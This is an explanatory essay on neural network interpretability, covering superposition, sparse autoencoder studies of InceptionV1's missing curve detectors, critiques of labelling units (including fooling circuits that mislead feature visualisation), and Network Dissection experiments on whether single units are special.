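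ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the triangle's total error drops from 1.5 to 0 when only one feature is present at a time. The remaining error comes from features that occur together, so it depends on how rare the features are. For simplicity, suppose that each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the others, and always has the value 1 when present. The triangle then has an average squared error of 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. If edge and red instead have their own units and the network always outputs the average for fur, the error is *p*(1 − *p*).

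| How often each feature occurs | Own units, fur left out | Triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 patch in 100 | 0.0099 | 0.00015 |
| 1 patch in 10 | 0.090 | 0.017 |
| 1 patch in 3 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 1 patch in 2 | 0.250 | 0.563 |

When the features matter equally, sharing units gives a lower error than leaving one feature out whenever the features occur in fewer than a third of patches. But if mistakes about fur matter only a tenth as much as mistakes about edge or red, and each feature occurs in one patch in ten, leaving fur out gives a weighted error of 0.009 and the triangle gives 0.012, so edge and red keep their own units.

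The trained networks behave in much the same way. Elhage and colleagues trained one network to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and did not represent the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented the four most important as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it arranged all five in a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so they interfere positively (by about 0.31), and ReLU alone does not remove that interference. The network learned a small negative bias that removes it, and longer feature vectors to make up for what the bias subtracts from the correct output.

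Elhage and colleagues also measured how much of a dimension each feature gets. A feature with a dimension to itself gets 1, while each feature gets 2/3 in the triangle, 1/2 in an opposite pair and 2/5 in the pentagon. In larger networks the features clustered at fractions like these, and they often switched suddenly from one arrangement to another. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of this regularity is specific to their toy model, and they write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

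The model therefore predicts one unit per concept when concepts are common or when there are enough units for all the important ones, provided that the non-linearity acts on the units themselves. It predicts that useful concepts will share units when they are rare and outnumber the units. Concepts that often appear together tend to get directions at right angles, and those that never appear together tend to get opposite directions.

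It is unclear whether the early layers of an image network give each concept its own unit or spread concepts over many units. A first-layer unit takes input from a tiny window with few useful things to detect, and all the later layers depend on edges. Both facts favour one unit per concept. But Elhage and colleagues list horizontal edges and curves as examples of rare features, because most positions in a photograph contain neither, and rarity favours spreading.

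### The missing curves

Gorton (2024) ran the most direct test in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, training sparse autoencoders on the same five early layers that Olah's team had sorted into families. Each autoencoder approximates a layer's outputs at one position in a picture as *x* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, where *b* is a constant list of numbers, the *d*ᵢ are the directions and the *f*ᵢ are their weights. Training penalises both the approximation error and the total size of the weights, so most weights are zero for any given picture.

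The autoencoder can have more directions than the layer has units, so it can find any concepts that share units. Gorton allowed twice as many directions as units in the first layer (128 for its 64 units), four times as many in the next two, and eight times as many in mixed3a and mixed3b. The training data came from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. Most positions, such as those in plain backgrounds, produce only small outputs, so Gorton sampled positions with large outputs more often.

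Gorton looked for curve detectors by showing the network artificial curves of many angles and radii, as the earlier researchers had done. Some of the autoencoder's directions in mixed3b closely matched the known curve units. Others responded to curves at angles that none of the known units responds to. The layer therefore carries information about those angles, but a researcher who inspected its units one by one would not find a detector for them.

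This is good evidence that simple concepts are spread over many units, but weaker evidence for the stronger claim that the layer packs unrelated concepts together. A curve between two preferred angles can produce moderate outputs from related units, as with the 20-degree curve above. Such a code is distributed but not arbitrary, because the units are related. The single block of directions that covers every angle in *Structuring Sparsity* also fits this interpretation.

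Gorton's examples of split units are more directly relevant to packing. Olah's team could not place unit 44 of conv2d1 in any family. The autoencoder divided it into directions for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrasts, and complex Gabor filters. One of these directions detects a brightness gradient fairly purely, although unit 44, which contributes most to it, looks like a mixture. In mixed3b, a boundary unit that responds more strongly to fur on one side was split into a general boundary direction and a fur-specific one, both at the same angle.

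The double-curve unit, number 359 in mixed3b, responds to curves at two very different angles, so it seemed an obvious candidate for superposition. The autoencoder found a direction for each curve, but also a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with heavier penalties on the weights. As the penalty rose, the double-curve direction weakened and the two single-curve directions grew stronger.

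That supports the suspicion, though it also shows that a setting chosen by the researcher affects how many concepts the method finds. A stronger preference for short descriptions will tend to favour "left curve" and "right curve" over "left curve or right curve", regardless of how the network uses the unit. Finding out which division the network uses would require testing whether later units treat the two curves differently. Gorton did not test this, but used photographs, optimised images and drawn curves to see what excites each direction.

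Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples without measuring how typical they are. For mixed3a and mixed3b, the autoencoders covered only one of the parallel branches in each layer, on the assumption that a concept would stay within one branch. In a later run over the whole of mixed3b, many directions crossed branches, and even the most concentrated one had only about 80% of its positive weight in the branch that Gorton had studied. The curve directions were among the most concentrated, so this problem affects the main result less. A follow-up, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), also reports examples of superposition across layers.

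### Readable directions in random networks

All of this depends on sparse autoencoders finding something the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by applying the autoencoders to untrained language models.

They used several versions of each of a range of Pythia models, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. One version was the normal trained model, and another was the model before training. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, either everywhere or everywhere except in the lists of numbers that represent words. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so a repeated word got different noise each time.

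They then trained autoencoders on the residual stream at various depths and scored 100 directions from each. The scoring works as follows:

1. A large language model reads passages in which the direction responds strongly and writes an explanation, such as "responds to the word *river*".
2. The researchers mark words in other passages, some where the direction responds and some where it doesn't.
3. The language model uses the explanation to judge which passages have the right words marked.

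A perfect explanation scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. In the larger models, the random versions scored about as well as the trained version, while the control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, the random versions did worse.

The directions differed between the trained and random models, however. Heap and colleagues measured whether each direction responded to a single word or to many. In the trained models, the directions became less tied to single words in the later layers, while in the random models most stayed tied to one word or a few at every depth. So the autoencoders had correctly found the identity of the input word in the random networks, and an explanation like "responds to *river*" was true. Heap and colleagues suggest that random weights preserve structure already in the text, or perhaps add to it, but leave open which.

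This weakens the case for early layers more than for late ones, because trained and random models are most alike by this measure in their early layers. Photographs also have structure. As Heap and colleagues recall, Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed in the 1990s that describing natural images as sums of a few elements is enough to explain the receptive fields of Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells. The edges an autoencoder finds in a network's first layers might therefore come from the structure of the photographs.

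Gorton's curve directions are harder to dismiss. Several of them match curve units that InceptionV1 certainly learned, and hand-written weights reproduce the behaviour of those units. For the directions in the gaps between those units, and for the split units, an obvious check would be to train the same autoencoders on an InceptionV1 with random weights, but Gorton did not include this check.

### The cat, the car and the letter V

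Cammarata, who had helped make the case for superposition, raised a different kind of objection in October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the messy units of InceptionV1. The essay is informal, and Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis. Its other half makes a similar argument about language models, but the best-known examples of superposition came from image networks.

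One of these, unit 55 of the late layer mixed4e, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and for years it was the standard example of a polysemantic unit. Cammarata now thinks it detects a shape. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), the shape is a sharp V that opens outwards, which also occurs in fox faces and in rising flames and jets of water. Round shapes suppress the unit.

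The journalist 高 (2026) explains in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that this took so long to notice partly because of the older feature visualisations. InceptionV1 learned from many pictures of cats and dogs, and the optimisation tended to add whiskers and fur, which made the unit look like an animal detector. Cammarata's team kept the procedure close to how real photographs excite the network, and also looked at what suppresses each unit most. The new label covers the old examples and several that nobody had connected with them. Under this label, the unit detects something quite simple, though it is far from the input.

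The other example is the car circuit from *Zoom In*. In the layer after the car unit, the car signal seems to spread over several units that mostly detect dogs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues interpreted this as the network storing "car" in a combination of dog units for later layers to recover, much as the toy network stores an edge in a combination of two units. Cammarata now reports that no later unit uses that combination. The team reportedly traced the signals, switched off connections, and found that the "dog" units respond to symmetrical things that face the camera, including both dogs and cars seen from the front. This signal feeds both the car circuit and the dog circuit, which is ordinary composition.

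The objection about reading back is strong, because storing a concept has no benefit unless something retrieves it, and the toy model makes no sense without that step. Cammarata adds that the car circuit was the only one of its kind that he and Olah ever found, and that as far as he knows nobody has published another. Superposition may still occur in the rest of InceptionV1, but without the car circuit as evidence, the hypothesis has much less direct support there than most people assumed.

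### A cleaner last layer

Cammarata also suggests a different cause for the messy units, the network's design. Early researchers could interpret almost none of the units in InceptionV1's last layer. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with later design changes meant to help deep layers learn, 99 to 100% of the last layer's units are easy to interpret. DeepTech深科技 identifies this network as a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. The figure therefore does not apply to the original InceptionV1. When Cammarata retrained that design, its deep layers were still messy, although he says that even the worst units had grown into neighbouring concepts rather than arbitrary ones.

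If a shortage of units had made the earlier network hard to interpret, the new one should be hard to interpret too, because it is about the same size and learns from the same photographs. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. In a small version, one unit covers many kinds of car, while in a large one separate units cover particular cars. He calls this pattern recursive generalisation, meaning that a unit starts with one concept and extends to related ones. In one example, a unit that starts with rapeseed flowers extends to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

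Two things weaken the argument. First, the triangle can be oriented so that each of the two units appears to represent a single concept while a combination of them represents a third. A last layer in which people can name every unit might therefore still represent further concepts in combinations of units. Second, it's hard to say when a chain of related things stops being one concept. Rapeseed and broccoli belong to the same plant family, but a critic could reasonably call a unit that responds to both of them and to dogs polysemantic.

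IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes the essay's wider claims. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

### Late layers and early ones

The V-shape unit, the car circuit and the last layer are all far from the input, whereas Gorton's curves and split units are in the first five layers. Cammarata mostly explains messiness that Olah's team did not find in the early layers. His explanation could be right about every late unit and still not account for the missing curves.

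One of Cammarata's experiments concerns an early layer, mixed3b, where Gorton found the missing curves. As 高 describes it, Cammarata cut the layer from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual path, so information cannot bypass the bottleneck. If a network combines unrelated concepts when it runs out of units, this one should have done so, but the ten units were all interpretable and simply broader than before. One unit for curves and rings replaced about ten curve detectors for separate angles, and two units for circles replaced a more varied set.

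This is the best evidence against arbitrary packing in an early layer, but it is less decisive than it looks because the toy model can also produce mergers. When two features tend to occur together and there is room for only one, the network of Elhage and colleagues represents their sum and drops the difference between them. Broad units are compatible with either account if the concepts they merge are correlated. Testing whether combinations of the ten units still carry the angle of a curve would distinguish the two accounts.

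Cammarata also compared the units with the directions that sparse autoencoders find. The directions reportedly responded several times more broadly than the original units, though one would expect them to respond more narrowly if autoencoders separate mixtures into purer parts. In Gorton's examples, the single-curve directions are narrower than the double-curve unit, but the general boundary direction is broader than the unit that preferred fur.

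Nobody appears to have tested the same directions on both counts. It would not be difficult to show Gorton's drawn curves to the early layers of the modernised network and see whether its units still leave gaps between angles. If there were no gaps, those in the older network would look like a fault of its 2014 design. If there were gaps, and removing an in-between direction made the next layer worse at detecting curves of that angle, the network would be using a simple concept that none of its units detects.

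## The view that the labels on units are partly supplied by the observer

The cat-and-car unit's weights stayed the same when Cammarata relabelled it as a V-shape detector. People had arrived at both labels by looking at pictures that excited the unit. Sceptics ask how much of such a label describes the network and how much comes from the person who wrote it. Studying directions instead of units doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody still has to name each direction by looking at what excites it.

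### A plane or a shiny tube

Räz relies on a distinction between a concept's extension and its meaning, which goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. The extension is the collection of things the concept applies to, and the meaning includes how the concept relates to others. Methods for finding concepts in networks work from a small part of an extension, usually a set of pictures, and many concepts fit the same pictures. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives the example of a set of pictures in which the basketballs are the only orange objects. A direction that separates the basketballs from everything else may then stand for "orange" rather than "basketball".

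Räz's aeroplane detector is unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes how they trained the network to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The scene labels included hangars and runways, but none mentioned aeroplanes. Bau, Zhu and colleagues named the unit by comparing the image areas where it responded strongly with the areas that a separate program marked as aeroplanes. The overlap was 9% of the area covered by either.

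Bau and colleagues then tested the unit on ImageNet photographs. A threshold on its output separated aeroplanes from other things with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of the success rates for aeroplanes and for everything else. Guessing would give 50%. The result is good for a unit nobody trained to find aeroplanes, but it doesn't rule out Räz's alternative, that the unit detects a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

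| Picture | If the unit detects aeroplanes | If it detects shiny, barred tubes |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | Responds | Responds |
| Flower | Silent | Silent |
| Polished railway carriage | Silent | Responds |
| Canvas-covered biplane | Responds | Silent |

Nearly all the test pictures resemble the first two rows. ImageNet has a few other tubular things, such as bullet trains, but they make up too few of its 1,000 classes to change the score much. A collection of railway carriages and old biplanes would be a better test.

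Räz connects the argument to a more radical version by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which some labels differ in meaning but no picture can separate them, such as "aeroplane" and "visible side of an aeroplane". Choosing the wrong one of these labels matters less in practice, because a researcher will still predict every output correctly. Labels that agree on every picture tried so far but disagree on others cause more trouble.

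### Choosing from a list

The software chose "aeroplane" because it had the highest score in a list of 1,825 concepts. Räz compares this to Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument in the philosophy of science, which is that the best available explanation may still be false if the true one is not among those considered.

The high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a show how this could happen in an early layer. They often respond at the boundaries of objects, so if the list of possible labels included "boundary" but not "fine detail next to coarse detail", they would probably be labelled "boundary". But *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that they also respond to changes in detail where there is no boundary between objects. Even the better label may be incomplete, because the visualisations show only greens and magentas on the finely detailed side, perhaps because some of the earlier units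 that feed the detectors respond slightly to those colours.

Some newer methods also compare labels only with each other. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) tests labels by generating pictures of each concept on a list of candidates and averaging the unit's output over them. A label's score is its average minus the lowest average on the list, divided by the difference between the highest and lowest averages. Suppose a unit averages 6 for aeroplanes, 5 for trains and 1 for flowers. "Aeroplane" then gets the maximum score of 1. Adding "shiny tube" to the list, with an average of 9, lowers the score for "aeroplane" to 0.625, although the unit hasn't changed.

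The standard for accepting a label can also be low. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) tested labels for 64 units in a late layer on new pictures from Google Images. It confirmed a label if the unit responded to at least 80% of pictures of the labelled thing, and 32 units passed. One of them, labelled "snowy mountain", responded to 95% of the pictures of snowy mountains but also to about 53% of the other pictures. If one picture in ten showed a snowy mountain, five out of six of this unit's responses would be to pictures of something else.

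### Whether networks need human concepts

Freiesleben questions an assumption behind all this labelling, that a network which does a human task must have learned the human concepts for it. A network that tells sweaters from shoes could use at least four kinds of feature:

- features that define the two classes, such as the shape of the object
- cues that people also use, such as shoelaces
- reliable cues that people ignore, such as a fine texture typical of sweaters
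- accidents of the training pictures, such as the background

Two kinds of evidence suggest that networks use a mixture. Engineers often adapt a trained network to a new task with little new data, which would not work if the network had learned only accidental patterns. But adding noise too faint for people to notice can make a network classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon, so it must rely partly on patterns that people don't use. Freiesleben speculates that there are probably many more useful non-human concepts than human ones.

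If that is right, the label on a unit may be only the nearest available word. Many researchers now accept this possibility. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines "concept" in a way that allows for concepts that people cannot name. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that the mismatch between human and network concepts would shrink if all neural systems came to learn the same concepts as they grew. Human brains would have to converge on those concepts too.

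Freiesleben also sets a higher standard for saying that a unit represents a concept. The unit must respond to instances of the concept, and removing or changing the unit must take away the network's ability to use that concept. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a common practical criterion that includes only the first condition, that the unit's output can classify the concept. The ImageNet test of unit 150 is evidence only for that condition.

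### A neuron with three meanings

Labels also depend on which examples a researcher has. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, took 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, two sets of text from Wikipedia, and novels. They gave each sentence to BERT, a language model, and recorded the 768 numbers in its final layer that represent the whole sentence, calling each number a neuron.

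The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meanings of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the sentences that activated it most described events and began with a date. In the novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and bags.

To find out how common this was, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and recorded any pattern they noticed. Some sets contained the ten sentences that most activated a neuron, others the ten furthest along a random direction, and others ten random sentences. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from but not whether the sentences had been chosen at random. Two annotators judged each set.

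| Source of the ten sentences | Number judged | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The patterns were therefore mostly real, but each neuron had 2.5 different ones on average across the four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues' explanation is that BERT places sentences on similar topics close together and each collection in its own region, so the ten sentences at the far end of a collection in any direction tend to share a topic. Similarly, "north" does not mean German-speaking or fishing, although most people in Italy's northernmost towns speak German and Norway's northernmost towns live largely from fishing.

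Some of the patterns probably came from the annotators. One of them found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 in 25.

This is a strong warning against naming a neuron from its top examples in one collection, but weaker evidence about early units. The numbers come from the final layer, and Bolukbasi and colleagues checked layers 2 and 7 only informally. The numbers also describe the model's running total, where single entries have no special role, so it isn't surprising that random directions did as well as neurons. Some meanings did hold across collections. For 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more frequent, or steadily rarer, in all four collections as the neuron's output rose, which would almost never happen by chance.

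Image units can be mislabelled in the same way. According to *Curve Detectors*, many of the photographs that most excite one curve unit in mixed3b show clocks. Someone who saw only those photographs could reasonably call it a clock detector, but drawings of plain curves excite it too.

### An image that shows the wrong thing

Feature visualisation builds an image from noise instead of using a collection, which seems to avoid the problem with examples. But *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that the image can have nothing to do with how a unit responds to photographs.

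They built a small "fooling circuit" and added it to InceptionV1. In one version, unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. A further unit, E, outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial images that occur during visualisation. This is easy to learn, because the artificial images never look like photographs. Unit B receives D minus a large number whenever E is 1, and unit C receives F minus the same number whenever E is 0. ReLU then applies to both, and the final unit, A, adds them. With 100 as the large number and an output of 8 for a clear feather or doughnut, the circuit works like this:

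| Input | D | F | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Artificial feather | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Artificial doughnut | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Geirhos and colleagues describe a circuit in which a unit acts as a feather detector for every photograph, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. When they gave every unit in the last layer such a circuit, they could make the visualisations show any image they chose, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

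A second method needs no detector for artificial images. Visualisation usually drives a unit's output far above anything a photograph produces, so the researchers added units that stay at zero until the output exceeds the level photographs produce. In one layer of another image network, ResNet-50, all 512 units then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

Such circuits have to be built deliberately, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They visualised units in its last layer, where each unit's class is known, and fed the images back into the network. At each layer, they measured how similar the response to these images was to the response to photographs of the same class. On their scale, two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualisations scored about 0 through the first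 two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only after that.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process photographs. Their experiment didn't test this for early units, since all the visualisations were of last-layer units. An image of a recognisable cat in strange colours should excite different colour and texture units from a photograph of a cat, and they accept that low-level differences like this would be fine. The test doesn't show whether the visualisation of a curve unit misrepresents that unit.

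### Testing the argument on edges

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing a unit's highest and lowest outputs, and the inputs that produce them, is generally not enough to predict its output for other inputs. This holds even for a plain weighted sum of more than one input.

The vertical-edge unit from the small network has weights of 1 for the three pixels in its right column and −1 for the three in its left column. Another unit could have weights of 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1 down the right and −2.8, −0.1 and −0.1 down the left. A square that is black on the left and white on the right gives both units their highest sum, 3, and the reverse gives both their lowest, −3. Their visualisations would therefore match. But the second unit depends almost entirely on the top row. If only the top right pixel is white, the first unit's sum is 1 and the second's is 2.8.

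Researchers can distinguish these units by reading their weights, although visualisation can't separate them. In the first layer, the weights (with any bias) determine the output for every possible input, so no untested image could prove the researcher wrong. This is a large advantage over unit 150, which comes after twelve convolutional layers.

The word "edge" is still a person's choice, though. A square that brightens smoothly from 0 on the left through 0.5 to 1 on the right gives the first unit a sum of 3, the same as a sharp edge. The exact description is "how much brighter the right column is than the left", and "edge" and "gradient" approximate it. So an observer supplies the label even here, but can also work out exactly where it fails.

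The advantage is smaller a few layers later. Researchers can vary the angle and radius of a drawn curve over their whole range, but they must choose which properties to vary, which brings back the problem of the incomplete list. Drawings can also push a unit far outside its normal range, as the curves that produced the strongest responses did, and Geirhos and colleagues hid their additional units there. Researchers therefore also need the evidence from photographs and weights.

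### The layered account as a premise

The sceptics' argument becomes more serious when researchers assume the standard account before they examine a network. Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2023), in *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, reviewed nine papers that connect the insides of networks to human concepts. In their background section, they note that what a network learns tends to become more complex with depth, and that "therefore" early layers represent colours, patterns and shapes, while later ones represent concepts such as "horse" and "gender". They cite a general article on deep learning for the claim about complexity and don't test the claim about what the layers represent.

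They also point out that all nine papers relied on human knowledge to identify the concepts. In one paper, a method sorted pictures of calm, wavy and shiny sea water into three separate concepts, whereas a person would probably call all three "ocean". If a researcher expects only simple things in early layers and looks only for colours and textures there, the resulting labels can't be independent evidence that early layers are simple.

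In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) discusses a network trained to predict a material's formation energy from the elements it contains. Its developers reported that the first layer grouped elements much as the periodic table does and that later layers responded more to interactions between elements. They attributed this to successive layers learning increasingly complex features, as in image networks. Duede objects that this explanation assumes what it is meant to show, because each layer transforms the numbers from the layer before but doesn't necessarily combine concepts.

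For the same reason, Duede rejects the argument that image networks must build up concepts because the visual cortex does. The resemblance between the two is in question, and the cortex has about ten times as much information flowing backwards as forwards, while these networks have no backward flow.

This is a fair criticism of applying the account to a new kind of network. It is less convincing for InceptionV1's curve units, because *Curve Circuits* used a hand-written network to test whether combining lines produces the right responses. Geirhos and colleagues also rely a little on the layered account when they argue that visualisations should resemble photographs in the middle layers, since that argument uses earlier descriptions of those layers as responding to parts of objects.

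### How defenders reply

Most defenders accept that a single method can mislead and recommend using several. Räz agrees, arguing that methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to produce the same error. For example, feature visualisation depends on optimisation, while finding a direction from labelled pictures does not. However, the methods aren't fully independent if the same person interprets both sets of results.

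Synthetic stimuli reduce the dependence on the available photographs. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* reports how units in an image network responded to 362 shapes that physiologists had designed for studying monkeys' brain cells. Räz suggests going further and building whole training sets with labels for parts and textures as well as animals, so that researchers can check their methods against known answers.

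A label is most convincing when it predicts something new. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that the same two groups of earlier units feed all the detectors, and hypothesises that one group responds to fine detail and the other to coarse detail. The paper then tests this with plain textures of varying fineness, and each group responded as predicted, mostly regardless of the texture's angle. This answers part of the bad-lot objection, since the label was not on any existing list and could have turned out to be wrong.

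*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) makes this kind of check routine by constructing new images from a proposed label and measuring whether the unit responds. But a new picture of an aeroplane is usually also a picture of a shiny tube, so a response doesn't show which label is right. To tell them apart, someone has to think of the second label and test pictures of shiny tubes that aren't aeroplanes, such as railway carriages.

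For language models, the simplest precaution is to use varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that each promote a particular next word, using examples from The Pile, a mixture of many text collections. Consistent behaviour across such a mixture is stronger evidence for a neuron's label than consistent behaviour on Quora questions alone, although the paper acknowledges that a neuron could still respond most strongly in only one kind of text.

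*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a more modest view of labels, taken from van Fraassen, in which a researcher can use a description for prediction and control without claiming that it captures the model's "real" concepts. On this view, the label "aeroplane" for unit 150 can be acceptable even though a person chose the word, but it would be a poor label if a polished railway carriage excited the unit just as much.

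## Whether single units are special

A unit is one of infinitely many directions in a layer. Labelling unit 150 "aeroplane" is evidence that units are special only if most other directions in the layer could not be labelled equally well. Some researchers have tested this by comparing units with other directions, and others by switching units off to see what the network gets wrong. Most studied late layers, where units detect things like beds and dogs, so it matters which layer each result comes from.

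### Why the unit axes could matter

Because ReLU acts on each unit separately, rotating a layer's sums before ReLU can lose information that later layers need. Suppose a layer computes a sum *u* for how edge-like a patch is and a sum *v* for how red it is, where a negative *v* means the patch is green. Later layers need only the positive part of each. If each sum has its own unit, ReLU removes only the negative part. If the layer instead mixes them, one unit receives (*u* + *v*)/√2 and the other receives (*u* − *v*)/√2. This is a rotation by 45 degrees, and the next layer can try to rotate the outputs back.

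| *u*, *v* | Own units, after ReLU | Mixed units, after ReLU | Mixed units, rotated back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0 (edge) | 3, 0 | 2.12, 2.12 | 3, 0 |
| 0, −3 (green) | 0, 0 | 0, 2.12 | 1.5, −1.5 |
| 3, −3 (green edge) | 3, 0 | 0, 4.24 | 3, −3 |

With mixed units, a green patch without an edge gives a false edge reading of 1.5. Training reduces errors like this, so it tends somewhat to align useful quantities with individual units. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) say that researchers had long used this argument informally to explain why any neurons are interpretable, and they add a more formal version.

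The tendency is only as strong as the need to cut something off at zero. If biases keep all of a layer's sums positive, as with units A and B in the earlier example, ReLU has no effect and a rotation does no harm. Directions are an imperfect alternative to units. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that scaling a layer's outputs can switch later neurons on or off, so the same direction can have different effects at different strengths.

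### Random directions that look meaningful

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made the best-known case against the idea that single units are special. They searched pictures that the network had not seen in training for the ones that most activated a particular unit. Then they searched for the pictures that produced the highest values of a randomly weighted sum of the outputs of all the units in the layer.

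In a network trained on handwritten digits, the pictures that most strongly activated one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, while those that most strongly activated one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Results looked similar for AlexNet with photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that in high layers, meaning is represented by the space as a whole rather than by individual units.

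They reached this conclusion by looking at pictures, without a score or a count, and claimed it only for high layers. They also acknowledged that the top pictures for a direction don't explain how it behaves on the rest of its inputs. The annotators who found as many patterns in random directions of BERT as in its neurons also looked only at top examples. Finding out whether units and random directions are equally good required scoring both on a whole collection of pictures.

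### Network Dissection

The overlap score behind the label for unit 150 comes from a method that does this. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, describe it as follows:

1. Collect pictures with labels for individual pixels. Their collection, Broden, has 1,197 concepts, which are colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes.
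2. Run all the pictures through the network and record the unit's output at every position. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these outputs exceed.
3. Enlarge the unit's map to the size of the picture and mark the pixels above the threshold. The marked pixels are the unit's mask, *M*.
4. Compare the mask with the pixels labelled as each concept, *L*, using the intersection over union: IoU = Σ|*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ|*M* ∪ *L*|. The sums run over the pictures.
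5. Give the unit the label with the highest IoU, and count the unit as a detector if its IoU is above 0.04.

For example, suppose the pictures have 100,000 pixels in total, so the mask has 500 pixels. Wheels cover 800 pixels, and 100 of these are in the mask. The union is 500 + 800 − 100 = 1,200 pixels, and the IoU is 100/1,200, or about 0.083. The unit counts as a wheel detector, although four fifths of its mask covers other things.

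The cut-off is therefore lenient for rare concepts but can be impossible to meet for common ones. If grey covers 20,000 of the pixels, a unit whose mask lies entirely on grey scores only 500/20,000, or 0.025, and fails. Broden also has no category for edges or curves, the concepts that matter most in early layers. Zhou, Bau and colleagues warn that a unit scores badly if its concept is missing from the list.

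People wrote a description of each unit after seeing its top image patches. To check the method, raters then judged whether each description was valid. The table shows how many units in each convolutional layer of AlexNet had a description the raters accepted.

| Layer | Units | Accepted | Colour | Texture | Part | Object | Material or scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
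| conv2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 0 | 22 | 6 |
| conv3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 13 | 109 | 17 |
| conv4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 17 | 127 | 23 |
| conv5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 16 | 114 | 29 |

Raters then voted on both kinds of label for these units without knowing which were automatic. In conv5, 91% of votes on the human descriptions and 71% of votes on the automatic labels were positive. In conv1, the figures were 82% and 37%. So people could describe many of the first layer's units, but the automatic labels were usually wrong, probably in part because the software had no word for "edge". Network Dissection is therefore much better evidence about late units than about early ones.

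### Rotating a layer

Zhou, Bau and colleagues used the method to test Szegedy's conclusion. If any direction matches concepts as well as a single unit does, randomly rotating a layer's axes should change which concepts they match, but not how many. They took a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places, applied random rotations to the 256 units of its last convolutional layer, conv5, and counted the different concepts that at least one axis detected. The count fell by 80%, and by less with smaller rotations. Rotation also reduced the number of detectors in a version trained on ImageNet.

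The rotation doesn't remove any information, because the next layer can undo it. When the researchers retrained the later layers on the rotated outputs, the network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% with unrotated outputs. A layer can therefore be about as useful for classifying pictures whether or not its axes match concepts people can name.

The experiment may also explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference. The pictures that most strongly activated one of the rotated directions consistently showed heads, so a person looking only at those pictures would have called that direction a head detector. Over the whole collection, however, it overlapped with heads less than the best single unit did.

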